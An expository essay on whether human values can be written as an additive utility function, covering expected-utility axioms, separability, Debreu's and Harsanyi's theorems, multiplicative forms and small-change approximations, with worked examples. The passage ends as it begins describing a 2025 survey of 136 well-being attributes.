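# Human values as a sum of components, and how well a utility function can approximate them

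## What does it mean to write a person's values as a sum?

People care about many things, such as health, family, money, freedom and honesty, and most important choices bring more of one and less of another. Decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they should, typically represents such preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The simplest way to build one is to score each thing the person cares about separately and add up the scores. Whether anyone's values really have this form is disputed.

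In 2009 a member of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, tried the method. The member listed things they wanted, gave each one points, and tested the points on pairs from the list. For each pair, they imagined having one thing and asked whether they would swap it for the other, then reversed the two. Often they would not swap in either direction. Wants from the same area of life compared tolerably well, but wants from different areas mostly seemed incomparable. The member settled on some vague numbers anyway and reviewed the results two months later. Some areas had gone very well and others not at all, and the member's only clear conclusion was that the numbers were wrong.

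The member asked whether anyone else had managed it. *[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function*, a later post on the same forum, described the thread, "Post Your Utility Function", as shocking because "basically no-one had any idea". One participant got no further than words like "comfort" and noticed that the draft was mostly a flattering self-portrait. Another reasonably replied that nobody can write down their own wave function either (the full description of a physical system in quantum mechanics), and that this does not show they lack one. One person's trial, with nothing to compare it against, is also weak evidence. The points may have failed because the list was poor, because the wants changed over two months, or because no such numbers exist.

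Another commenter assumed that people have utility functions defined over whole states of the world, but objected to splitting such a function into small functions that each cover one part of the world and then adding them together. Suppose that a car is worth 5, a bicycle 3 and a set of car keys 1, and that a person may choose two of the three. The car and the bicycle have the highest sum, 8, but the person who chooses them cannot start the car. The same problem arises less obviously with food, whose worth depends on what one has eaten lately, and with an internet connection, whose worth depends on having a computer, electricity and some free time.

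So a person might have a utility function that is not a sum, and it helps to see what having one at all involves.

### Numbers that rank and numbers that measure

A person prefers A to B when they consider A more desirable, and is indifferent when they consider the two equally desirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), when there are finitely many outcomes, a utility function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The outcomes can then be ranked from worst to best, with ties allowed, and the utility function can use any numbers that increase with rank and are equal for tied outcomes.

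Any numbers that put the options in the right order will do. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives 3, 2 and 1 as one utility function and 100, 0 and −8 as another. Both are correct because the numbers are ordinal, meaning that they only rank the options. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and others held that choices could never reveal more than a ranking. In the 1930s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, some economists wanted to drop every notion of utility beyond ranking to rid their subject of psychological hedonism.

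A ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers only represent a ranking, the best outcome could just as well be numbered 10, since the order of the four outcomes would stay the same. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second gamble would look better.

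Decisions under risk require an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful and only the zero and the unit are conventions. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales for temperature. It makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius "twice" 10 degrees Celsius, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees in Fahrenheit. But the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30 on either scale.

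Frank Ramsey worked out in 1926 how to put preferences on such a scale, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who likes Cardiff best for a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until they don't mind which they get. If that happens at a chance of three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

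The procedure assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each prize by its chance and adding the results. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not simply assert this. They proved that it follows from four conditions on a person's preferences among outcomes and lotteries:

- Completeness, as above, now covering lotteries too.
- Transitivity, likewise.
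- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
- Independence: if the person likes B at least as much as A, then replacing A by B inside a lottery, and leaving the rest of it alone, never makes that lottery worse in their eyes.

Anyone who meets all four ranks lotteries by the expected utility of some utility function, and the preferences fix that function except for its zero and unit. The converse holds as well. (*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, that only the final chances of the prizes matter and not the number of draws it takes to reach them. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as a technical assumption.)

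Continuity in particular strikes some people as unreasonable because it implies that a person would accept some chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. Many say they would accept none. Steele and Stefánsson answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the same people would take the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped.

In this theorem, expected utility is a sum over possible outcomes, only one of which will happen, with the utility of each multiplied by its probability. The utility of a single outcome need not be a sum over the things a person cares about within it. Someone can meet all four conditions and still value a car with its keys at 9 and either of them alone at nearly nothing. The theorem therefore gives the kind of function the LessWrong commenter had in mind, which assigns a number to each whole state of the world, rather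 than a list of points to add up.

### Adding up the parts

The list of points is much older than the theorem. In 1772 the chemist Joseph Priestley asked Benjamin Franklin for advice on a hard decision, and Franklin replied that he could not tell him what to choose but could tell him how. Franklin would divide a sheet of paper into two columns, one for reasons in favour and one for reasons against, and fill them in over three or four days. Then he struck out reasons of equal weight on opposite sides. If one reason in favour seemed to equal two against, he struck out all three. The reasons that remained showed which side was stronger. Franklin called this moral or prudential algebra, though he assigned no numbers and admitted that nobody can weigh reasons with algebraic precision. The method assumes that a reason keeps its weight whatever else is on the sheet.

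Analysts now do the same with explicit scores. Morton, in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes this as a divide-and-conquer strategy in which analysts score an option on each attribute separately, then combine the scores, typically by adding them. The British government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends a version of this to officials whose options have both monetary and non-monetary benefits.

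An example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how the arithmetic works. Someone is choosing between two flats. Flat A is small and central and costs £800 a month. Flat B is larger, is in the suburbs and costs £600. They care about location, size and cost, and score each flat on all three. The last three rows of the table show what happens when they add two more considerations.

| | Flat A | Flat B |
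|---|---|---|
| Location | +2 | −2 |
| Size | −1 | +3 |
| Cost | −3 | −1 |
| **Total** | **−2** | **0** |
| Short or long commute | +1 | −1 |
| Getting up later or earlier | +1 | −1 |
| **Total with the extra rows** | **0** | **−2** |

Flat B wins when the list has three rows, and flat A wins by the same margin when it has five, even though the flats haven't changed. The longer list mistakenly counts the same advantage three times, because a short commute and a later alarm are part of what makes a central location good.

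One might think the cure is to avoid items that tend to go together, but that is not quite right. Location and cost go together too, since central flats usually cost more, and the flat hunter is still right to count both. Paying less is worth something to them wherever the flat is. A short commute, by contrast, has no worth here beyond what the score for location already includes. (For somebody who scored location only for the view and the neighbours, the commute would deserve a row of its own.)

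Some vocabulary makes this more exact. Location, size and cost are attributes, the things a person cares about in an outcome. A component is the function that turns the level of one attribute into its contribution to total utility. A utility function is additive when it equals the sum of its components, each depending on one attribute only:

U(size, location, cost) = V₁(size) + V₂(location) + V₃(cost)

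If a flat's 40 square metres contribute 1, its central location 2 and its £500 rent −1, its utility is 2. People often also put a weight in front of each component to set how much it counts against the others. A weight has meaning only relative to the scale it multiplies. Someone who measures rent in pounds needs a weight a hundredth the size of the one they would use for hundreds of pounds, even though they care about money just as much. So "cost matters twice as much as size" has no definite meaning until the scales for cost and size are specified.

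A component also differs from how pleased a person would be to learn about one attribute. Someone who learns that they will be renting a flat of 200 square metres may well be displeased, because the size suggests an unaffordable rent or a remote suburb. The component for size measures only what the extra space contributes, with location and cost held fixed.

Writing values as a sum is attractive because it requires few numbers. Take ten things that a person either has or lacks. They can occur in 1,024 combinations, and a utility function with no structure may need a separate number for each. An additive one needs ten numbers, one for having each thing, if lacking it counts as zero. However, each thing's contribution must stay the same regardless of which of the other nine the person has, and the car keys do not meet this requirement. The next question is when preferences allow this, a condition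 called separability.

An additive function need not be linear. Suppose the component for size is 0 at 20 square metres, 3 at 40 and 4 at 60. The first 20 extra square metres add 3 and the next 20 add only 1, so the component is a curve that flattens out. The function is still additive, because going from 20 to 40 square metres adds 3 whether the location is the centre or the suburbs and whether the price is £500 or £800. It would be linear only if its components rose or fell in straight lines, so that each further square metre was worth the same as the last.

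The difference between linear and additive functions matters for judging objections. Several people in the 2009 thread objected that extra money is worth less and less to someone who already has plenty, which rules out a linear function of money but not an additive one. The car keys example counts against both. The commenter who raised it wrote of "linear combinations" of small functions, but that phrase only means a weighted sum, and the small functions themselves can be nonlinear.

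### What the sum is supposed to be true of

Saying that the flat hunter's values are a sum could be a claim about what the flat hunter will choose, how they think, or what they ought to choose. These claims need different evidence, and people switch between them without noticing.

Economists usually mean the claim about choice. Friedman (2009) writes in *ambiguity of utility* that a utility function, to an economist, describes how a person will act, whereas Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used "utility" to mean roughly happiness and held that people ought to maximise the total of it. On the economist's reading, the totals of −2 and 0 predict that the flat hunter takes flat B, but they don't describe what goes on in the flat hunter's head. Choices don't always reveal preferences either, since a person who takes the apple because they believe the banana is made of wax has not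 shown that they prefer apples to bananas.

The claim about thought is that people choose by scoring considerations and adding up the scores. Something close to this happens when a person spends a few days listing and weighing pros and cons on paper, as Franklin described. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't support the claim, because it shows that a person's preferences fit a certain function, not that the person ever consults one. Most philosophers think preferences are judgements that explain choices, but a person can judge that B is better than A without adding anything up.

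Meacham and Weisberg (2011) distinguish two readings of decision theory, one descriptive and one normative. Their descriptive reading covers both predicting behaviour and describing the structure of belief and desire behind it. It seems better to separate these here, because a formula can predict choices well without resembling the process that produces them. On the normative reading, the flat hunter should take flat B, given what they care about. This "should" is narrower than Bentham's "ought", which concerned everyone's happiness and not just one person's preferences.

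The discussion of the later LessWrong post soon mixed different meanings of "utility function". The writer intended advice and insisted that a utility function should not model a person's current behaviour, since that would make everybody perfectly rational already. One reader answered that their own utility function corresponds to specific structures in their brain. Another proposed using a machine to scan the brain and extract the function. The writer replied that this would only reveal what a person was going to do anyway, and that trying to optimise it would be like a falling apple trying to optimise falling.

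The writer also offered their own utility function, calling it "the sum of the things I value". It gives positive value to people's lives, happiness, fun and freedom of choice, negative value to disease, pain and sadness, and a large extra penalty to human extinction. It also weights the happiness of the writer and those close to them above that of strangers, and more strongly when the writer's own well-being is low. This last condition makes the function non-additive, because how much a stranger's happiness adds depends on the writer's well-being. This is an interaction, meaning that the worth of one attribute depends on the level of another.

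## When can preferences be written as a sum?

The LessWrong writer's formula contained an interaction, so it was not a sum. But many utility functions can represent the same ranking of outcomes, so a ranking whose usual formula contains an interaction may also have a formula that is a plain sum. Whether it does depends on separability, which means that a person's preferences over some attributes stay the same whatever the levels of the others.

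### Weak and strong separability

*Separability*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, defines weak and strong separability. Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of two outcomes that differ in a single attribute never depends on the other attributes. Preferences about rent usually meet this condition, since people would rather pay less for the same flat, whatever it is like.

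Someone who enjoys a glass of wine now and then, but not every day, does not have weakly separable preferences over the days of the week. They would like a glass on Tuesday if they had none on Monday, but would rather not have one if they drank on Monday. A preference for equality also violates weak separability. Someone who wants four friends to be equally happy would rather have the fourth at level 2 than at level 8 if the other three are at 2, but would prefer 8 if the other three are at 8.

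Strong separability requires that the ranking of outcomes never depend on the attributes they share, even when the outcomes differ in several others. Suppose a person cares about pay, holidays and health, and always wants more of each. While healthy, they prefer £40,000 with 20 days' holiday to £34,000 with 30 days. If they had a chronic illness, they would prefer the longer holiday. Their preferences are weakly separable, because more of any one attribute is always better, but not strongly separable, because the trade-off between pay and holidays depends on health.

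Every additive function produces strongly separable preferences. When two outcomes have the same level of an attribute, that attribute's component adds the same amount to both totals, so it cannot affect which total is higher. Franklin relied on this when he crossed out equal reasons on opposite sides of his sheet.

### Debreu's theorem

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that the reverse also holds under some conditions. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) states a slightly more general version. It applies to preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means roughly that a tiny change in an outcome cannot overturn a clear preference. At least three attributes must matter to the person, and each must be able to vary without gaps, as income nearly can but the number of one's children cannot. Such preferences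 have a continuous additive utility function if and only if they are strongly separable.

Rankings alone can yield components with meaningful sizes, because one attribute can be measured against another. Suppose a rise in pay from £30,000 to £33,000 is worth 1. If a person is indifferent between £33,000 with 20 days' holiday and £30,000 with 25 days, then going from 20 to 25 days is also worth 1. If they are also indifferent between £33,000 with 25 days and £30,000 with 32 days, then going from 25 to 32 days is worth 1 too. The component for holidays is therefore 0 at 20 days, 1 at 25 and 2 at 32, so it rises more slowly as holidays get longer. Strong separability guarantees that these answers do not depend on the person's health, and that measuring holidays against health instead of pay would give consistent results.

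The components are unique up to multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant to each. Rescaling the component for holidays alone would change how many days make up for a given loss of pay. The result is an interval scale, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but deriving it doesn't require lotteries. *Separability* suggests using this result against the economists who held that utility can only rank options. If rational preferences are strongly separable and a proper utility function for them has to be additive, only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Both conditions are debatable, and the person with the chronic illness, for example, does not seem irrational.

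With ten attributes, checking strong separability could mean testing over a thousand groups for independence from the rest. W. M. Gorman found a shortcut in 1968, which Keeney (1976) describes in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*. If two groups of attributes overlap, and preferences within each group do not depend on anything outside it, then the same is true of the two groups combined, of their overlap, and of what remains of each without the overlap. For pay, holidays and health, it is enough to check that health does not affect the trade-off between pay and holidays, and that pay does not affect the trade-off between holidays and health.

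With only two attributes, weak and strong separability amount to the same condition, and it does not suffice. Give pay and holidays three levels each, 0, 1 and 2, and write pay first. Suppose someone always wants more of both, is indifferent between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and is indifferent between (1, 2) and (2, 1). If their preferences are a sum, then

V₁(0) + V₂(1) = V₁(1) + V₂(0)

V₁(1) + V₂(2) = V₁(2) + V₂(1)

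Adding the two equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives V₁(0) + V₂(2) = V₁(2) + V₂(0), so the person must also be indifferent between (0, 2) and (2, 0). If they prefer (2, 0), no sum represents their preferences, even though those preferences may still be complete, transitive and weakly separable. For two attributes, the theorem therefore adds the Thomsen condition, which requires the third indifference to hold whenever two indifferences arranged like these do.

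Continuity deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. It has no observable consequences on its own, but Wakker gives an example of observations that are consistent with each of the theorem's conditions separately but not with all of them together, so continuity does have some empirical content when combined with the others. The theorem also does not apply when attributes cannot vary continuously, as with ten things that a person either has or lacks. In such cases, separability is still necessary for writing preferences as a sum, but it is not always sufficient. Mathematicians have found the exact conditions for finite lists, but these conditions form an infinite series, and there is no straightforward way to test them.

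### Changing the list of attributes

When preferences over a list are not separable, the problem may be the list. *Separability* argues that if someone has a basic desire for happiness, then more happiness, with everything else they care about unchanged, should always be better. If it is not, the list has left out or misdescribed something they care about. The wine drinker's list could record, for each day, whether they have wine and whether they had it the day before.

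*Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) gives a formula for the value of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The right amount of peanut butter depends on the amount of jelly, so the thicknesses of the two fillings are not separable. The formula therefore treats the ratio of peanut butter to jelly as a fourth attribute, alongside the thicknesses of the bread, peanut butter and jelly. It has one factor for each attribute, and each factor has its own best level.

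However, Debreu's theorem assumes that the attributes can vary freely, and after this repair the four attributes cannot, because the two thicknesses determine the ratio. This kind of repair can also make separability trivial, since every utility function is a sum with one term if "the whole outcome" may count as an attribute. So we can learn something about a person's values from separability only when the list of attributes is reasonably short and nobody has adjusted it after each failure.

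### Products that are sums in disguise

An exercise in *Separability* imagines a person who cares only about wealth and height, and whose utility is wealth in pounds multiplied by height in metres. This looks like an interaction. An extra £10,000 adds 16,000 to the product at a height of 1.6 metres and 18,000 at 1.8 metres. But if wealth and height are both positive, one can take logarithms:

log(wealth × height) = log(wealth) + log(height)

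The logarithm of the product is a sum, and it puts all outcomes in the same order as the product because it rises whenever the product rises. On this scale, doubling the person's wealth adds the same amount at any height, so the interaction came from the scale, not the preferences.

Changing the scale cannot remove the wine drinker's interaction, however. The drinker prefers wine to no wine on some Tuesdays and the reverse on others, and this reversal remains because every permissible change of scale keeps the order of preferences. The same problem arises for wealth and height if wealth can be negative. For someone in debt, extra height lowers the product, so even weak separability fails.

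So one cannot tell whether preferences are additive just by looking at a formula. Abbas objects to additive value functions because the amount of money needed to make up for a loss of air depends on how much air a person has left. This is a good objection to the linear function Abbas considers, but not to an additive function whose air component flattens out as air becomes plentiful. Abbas offers xy^η as an alternative, where the exponent η sets the trade-off between x and y. For positive amounts, the logarithm of this function is also a sum, log x + η log y.

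### What changes when the outcome is uncertain

Taking logarithms is harmless only when every option has a certain outcome. Suppose wealth is either 1 or 2 (in units of £100,000) and height is either 1 or 2 metres. One coin toss gives a person either the high level of both or the low level of both. A second gives either high wealth with low height or low wealth with high height. If utility is the product of wealth and height, the first toss has an expected utility of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the second has (2 + 2)/2 = 2. If utility is the base-2 logarithm of the product, the expected utilities are (2 + 0)/2 and (1 + 1)/2, which both equal 1. So two people can rank every certain outcome the same way and still disagree about these gambles. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, only the zero and the unit of a utility function can be chosen freely, and taking the logarithm changes more than those.

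Abbas gives an example that goes the other way, from a sum to a product. Someone receives x this year and y next year, and ranks certain payments by x + βy, where β discounts the later money. Suppose they are averse to risk in the total, with a utility of −e^(−γ(x + βy)), where γ measures how averse they are. This equals the product −e^(−γx) × e^(−γβy). Ignoring the discount, they would prefer a certain payment in only one of the two years to a coin toss between both payments and neither.

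Peter Fishburn identified the exact condition under which preferences under risk can be written as a sum. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) calls it additive independence. The person must care only about the chances of each attribute's levels taken separately, not about which levels occur together. The simplest test uses the two coin tosses above, which both give an even chance of the best and the worst level on each attribute. The expected value of a sum depends only on those chances, so anyone with an additive utility function must be indifferent between the tosses. If the attributes have more than two levels, the person must be indifferent whichever two levels are chosen from each attribute.

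Bacchus and Grove describe someone who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. To this person, an even chance of both or neither is worth 2.5, an equal chance of all four outcomes is worth 2, and an even chance of health alone or wealth alone is worth 1.5. A sum would give all three gambles the same value, because the chances of health and of wealth are one half in each. For choices without risk, only the order of the outcomes matters, so the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 would represent the same person equally well, and they are a sum, with 2 for health and 1 for wealth.

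The test is therefore much harder to pass than separability. To pass it, a person must be completely indifferent to whether good things arrive together, and people can reasonably care about this. One person may fear ending up with nothing, while another may think that money is of little use without the health to enjoy it.

### Keeney's multiplicative form

People whose preferences fail Fishburn's test may still satisfy a weaker condition called utility independence, which Ralph Keeney defined in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*. A group of attributes is utility independent if a person's preferences among gambles on those attributes do not depend on the levels of the other attributes. Unlike Fishburn's condition, this allows the person to care about which levels occur together. It is still stronger than the condition in Gorman's result, because it covers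 gambles as well as outcomes that are certain.

If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. For two attributes the multiplicative form is

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + k·k₁k₂·U₁U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the components, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The weight k₁ is the utility of having the first attribute at its best and the second at its worst, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse. The interaction constant k measures how much a higher level of one attribute raises or lowers the value of improving the other.

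Suppose both weights are 0.4. The outcome with both attributes at their best must have utility 1, so 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.16k = 1, which makes k = 1.25. The coin toss between best-best and worst-worst then has expected utility (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and the toss between best-worst and worst-best has (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. An additive function would give both tosses the same expected utility. If both weights are 0.7 instead, k is about −0.82. The first toss still has expected utility 0.5, but the second now has 0.7 and is the better gamble.

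Attributes with a positive constant are complements, so each is worth more when the other is present. *Factored Utility*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a flight and a hotel room booked for the same day. Attributes with a negative constant are substitutes, such as two outings on one day for somebody who would enjoy only one. Small details can change whether two attributes are complements or substitutes. If both outings are to places that are far away but close to each other, the long journey may be worth making only for the two together.

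For more attributes the formula is 1 + kU = (1 + kk₁U₁)(1 + kk₂U₂)…, with one bracket for each attribute. The single constant k governs every interaction, so either all the attributes are complements or all are substitutes. The formula therefore cannot represent a traveller for whom flight and hotel are complements but two outings are substitutes. If each attribute is utility independent but some groups of attributes are not, a longer multilinear formula applies. It has a separate constant for every group, so it simplifies little when there are many attributes.

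Utility independence can also fail outright. For health and wealth it implies that a person would take the same financial gambles whether well or ill. Abbas works through the case of a cancer patient who is indifferent to financial risk at full quality of life and averse to it at any lower quality, which the multiplicative form cannot represent. (The designers of some widely used health scores nevertheless adopted that form.)

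### Sums over overlapping groups

Another approach keeps the sum but lets its terms cover several attributes at a time. Suppose the wine drinker values each glass at 2 and subtracts 3 whenever they drink on two days running. Wine on Monday and Wednesday is worth 4, wine on Monday alone 2, and wine on Monday and Tuesday only 1. This is not a sum over days. But it is a sum over pairs of neighbouring days:

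U = f₁(Monday, Tuesday) + f₂(Tuesday, Wednesday) + …

Tuesday occurs in two of the terms, so the groups overlap. Bacchus and Grove call this generalised additive independence, and they show that Fishburn's test also applies here. The person must be indifferent between two gambles whenever every combination within each group has the same probability in both. The wine drinker can care about the chance of drinking on both Monday and Tuesday, but once those probabilities are fixed, they must not care whether wine on Monday tends to go with wine on Friday.

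For many utility functions, you can find the groups by drawing a diagram. Each attribute is a dot, and a line joins two dots if the person cares how those two attributes are combined even when all the others are fixed. A group is a set of dots that are all joined to each other, with no other dot joined to all of them. The days of the week form a chain, so the groups are the six pairs of neighbouring days. But when three attributes are all joined to each other, the diagram cannot show whether the person's utility consists of three pairwise terms or needs a single term for all three.

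Writing preferences as a sum can take far fewer numbers. A week has 128 patterns of wine and no wine, but a sum over six pairs of days, with four combinations each, needs at most 24 numbers. For ten yes-or-no attributes, a function with no structure needs 1,024 numbers, or 1,023 if having none of the attributes counts as zero. The following comparison of the different forms uses that zero point.

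| Form of the utility function | Numbers needed for ten yes-or-no attributes |
|---|---|
| No structure | 1,023 |
| Sum with a term for every pair | 55 |
| Multiplicative | 11 |
| Additive | 10 |

The 55 numbers are one for each of the 10 attributes and one for each of the 45 pairs. The multiplicative form needs only one more number than the additive form, the interaction constant, because it makes strong assumptions about how all the interactions are related.

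An additive function also makes gambles easier to evaluate. Bacchus and Grove point out that it requires only the probability of each attribute separately, ten probabilities in this case, whereas a function with no structure requires the probability of every combination. Sums over small groups of attributes keep some of this advantage, but they are harder to obtain from a person than a plain sum, for which one can ask about each attribute on its own. *Factored Utility* notes that an attribute may belong to many groups, so the questions about one group get entangled with the questions about others.

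### Harsanyi's theorem, between people and within one

All the results so far concern sums over attributes. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about sums over people, and several writers have since applied it to the motives of a single person.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people and a ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall. It has three premises:

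- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility.
- The overall ranking obeys them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking then orders options by the expected sum of the individual utilities, if their units are chosen suitably. If the units are fixed in advance, the sum is weighted.

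*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short proof. Each person's utilities form a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and so do the overall utilities. If the overall list were not a weighted sum of the personal lists (plus a constant), one could shift probability between outcomes in a way that kept everyone's expected utility the same but changed the overall expected utility. Everyone would then be indifferent between the original and shifted probabilities, but the overall ranking would place one above the other, which the third premise forbids.

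An example adapted from *Separability* shows how much this rules out. Two people can have utilities of (20, 0), (0, 20) or (10, 10). A coin toss between the two unequal outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 10, so both are indifferent between the toss and (10, 10), and the overall ranking must be too. If the two unequal outcomes are equally good overall, each is exactly as good as (10, 10). Anyone who thinks equality is good in itself will reject this conclusion, so critics have attacked the third premise and the use of the expected utility axioms for the overall ranking.

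The same reasoning applies when one person's motives take the place of the people. *A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post of 2013, gives the example of someone whose concerns include their own welfare, their family's welfare, the total welfare of everybody and the survival of civilisation. Hänni mentions other candidates, such as a person's future selves, the virtues they want to embody and the moral theories they are undecided between. Each motive ranks outcomes as the person would if it were their only motive. If these rankings and the person's overall preferences all obey the axioms, and the person follows their motives wherever these agree, then their overall utility is a weighted sum with one term for each motive.

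This conclusion is in one respect weaker than additivity over attributes, because each motive evaluates whole outcomes and can include any interactions between attributes. A desire to get around town can assign a value of 9 to a car with its keys and 0 to either alone, and still be one term in the sum. The weights are unique only if no motive on the list is a combination of others. If someone lists both "my welfare" and "my life satisfaction" and means nearly the same thing by them, very different pairs of weights will fit their choices almost equally well.

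*Separability* offers a quicker argument that cravings and moral convictions combine as a sum. If two outcomes satisfy every other motive equally, a person will plausibly prefer the morally better one. But this only establishes weak separability, and Debreu's theorem requires a stronger condition. Harsanyi's premises imply a sum because they also cover gambles, which makes them easier to doubt.

The premise about agreement between motives implies that a person is indifferent between two options if each of their motives is. Suppose a person cares about family and work, and a weekend scores 1 on either motive if all of it is devoted to that motive, 0.5 if half is and 0 if none is. Splitting the weekend equally scores 0.5 on both motives, and so, on average, does tossing a coin to decide which gets all of it. The person must therefore be indifferent between splitting and tossing, but many people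 would rather split. One explanation is that the scores are wrong, since half a weekend with one's family may be worth more than half as much as a whole one. If half a weekend scores 0.7, the sum already favours splitting. But someone might also want a balanced life for reasons these scores don't capture. Hänni thinks a human mind probably has some preferences that belong to none of its parts. One can always add a motive called "balance", but if every such disagreement leads to a new motive, the premise can never turn out false.

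Differing beliefs are less of a problem when summing one person's values than when summing the preferences of different people. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) recounts how Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem breaks down when people's beliefs differ. Two friends may both want to bet against each other on a match because each expects to win, so their agreement reflects a difference of opinion rather than a common interest. Mongin called this spurious unanimity. A person's concerns for family and work normally draw on the same beliefs, so the problem hardly arises. It does arise if the components are the person's earlier and later selves, because they know different things.

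Preferences about money or health plausibly obey the axioms, but fairness is harder to fit. A parent with one concert ticket and two children may think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the ticket to either child, yet in expected utility theory a toss can never be better than both of its results. A person who would not accept even the smallest chance of telling a lie, whatever the gain, violates continuity. Hänni raises a similar doubt about duties and virtues, which may not correspond to rational preferences over ways the world could be.

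This still assumes that the person's overall preferences obey the axioms, which anyone who doubts that people have utility functions won't accept. *A fungibility theorem* tries to avoid this assumption, using a result it credits to Stuart Armstrong. Call a plan efficient if no other available plan does better on one of the person's values without doing worse on another. If the person can choose between plans at random, then every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum of their values, with no negative weights. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between two values, such as how much money an hour of the person's time is worth. So a person who wants more of everything they value seems to have a reason to adopt such a sum, even if their present preferences are incoherent.

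Commenters on the post objected that the weights may depend on which options are available. Suppose a person always picks the option with the highest product of its scores for family and work. If the two scores must be positive and add up to 1, the person picks 0.5 for each, which fits equal weights on family and work. Now suppose work becomes twice as productive, so that the family score plus half the work score must equal 1. The person then picks 0.5 for family and 1 for work, which fits giving work half the weight of family. Both choices are efficient, but no fixed pair of weights explains both.

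One reply is that the person should choose a single plan for their whole life, covering every set of options they might face, because one set of weights would then suit the entire plan. But which plans are efficient depends on how likely the person thinks each situation is. Someone who learns something important at forty can keep the weights that suited their beliefs at twenty or work out new ones, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

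## What did researchers find when they measured the components?

A person's utility function is exactly a sum only under demanding conditions, but almost any utility function is approximately a sum for small changes in the person's life. Economists have relied on this approximation to measure how much people value things as different as their children's health and their trust in the courts.

### Why sums work for small changes

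Marginal utility is the utility that a person gains from a small increase in one attribute, starting from what they now have. If the utility function is smooth, meaning that it has no jumps or kinks, then small changes in several attributes change utility by approximately

Δu ≈ M₁Δw₁ + M₂Δw₂ + …

Here Δw₁ is the change in the first attribute and M₁ is its marginal utility. We can see why this works by making the changes one at a time. The first adds about M₁Δw₁. Because attributes can interact, it may also alter the marginal utility of the second, but only slightly if the change is small. Ignoring this causes an error roughly proportional to Δw₁ × Δw₂, and the product of two small numbers is much smaller than either.

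Take u = √(xy), starting from x = y = 100. Utility is then 100, and both marginal utilities are 0.5.

| Change | Predicted by the sum | Actual change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of x | +0.5 | +0.499 |
| One unit moved from y to x | 0 | −0.005 |
| Fifty more units of x | +25 | +22.5 |
| Fifty units moved from y to x | 0 | −13.4 |

The sum is nearly perfect for single units, but its error grows roughly with the square of the change. When fifty units move from y to x, the sum leaves out a loss of 13.4, which is over 2,600 times the loss from moving one unit.

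The error at fifty units comes from the straight-line approximation, not from adding the components. The logarithm of √(xy) is exactly ½ log x + ½ log y, however large the change.

The errors can also all be in one direction. Someone with the utility function √(xy) prefers balanced combinations to lopsided ones. A fall in the linear sum always means that this person is worse off, even after a large change, but they can also be worse off when the sum rises. For example, gaining 60 units of x and losing 50 of y raises the sum by 5 but lowers utility by 10.6.

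Smoothness matters too. Someone with 100 left shoes and 100 right shoes gains nothing from another left or right shoe alone, but gains a pair from getting both. Summing the separate gains predicts no gain from the two together, and starting with more shoes does not fix this. The argument also fails for a set of car keys, because a person cannot have slightly more of it.

Where it does apply, one number per attribute is enough. National accounts use a similar shortcut by weighting goods by their prices. In theory, shoppers buy each good until the last pound they spend on it brings as much utility as a pound spent on anything else, so prices are proportional to marginal utilities. Good family relationships have no market price, so economists have to ask people about them to estimate their marginal utility.

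### A survey with 136 attributes

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) built on a survey that three of the team had run with another economist in 2011 and published in 2014. For that survey, they compiled 136 "aspects of well-being" from works of philosophy, psychology and economics. Of these, 113 concerned the respondent's own life and 23, such as equality of opportunity, concerned society.

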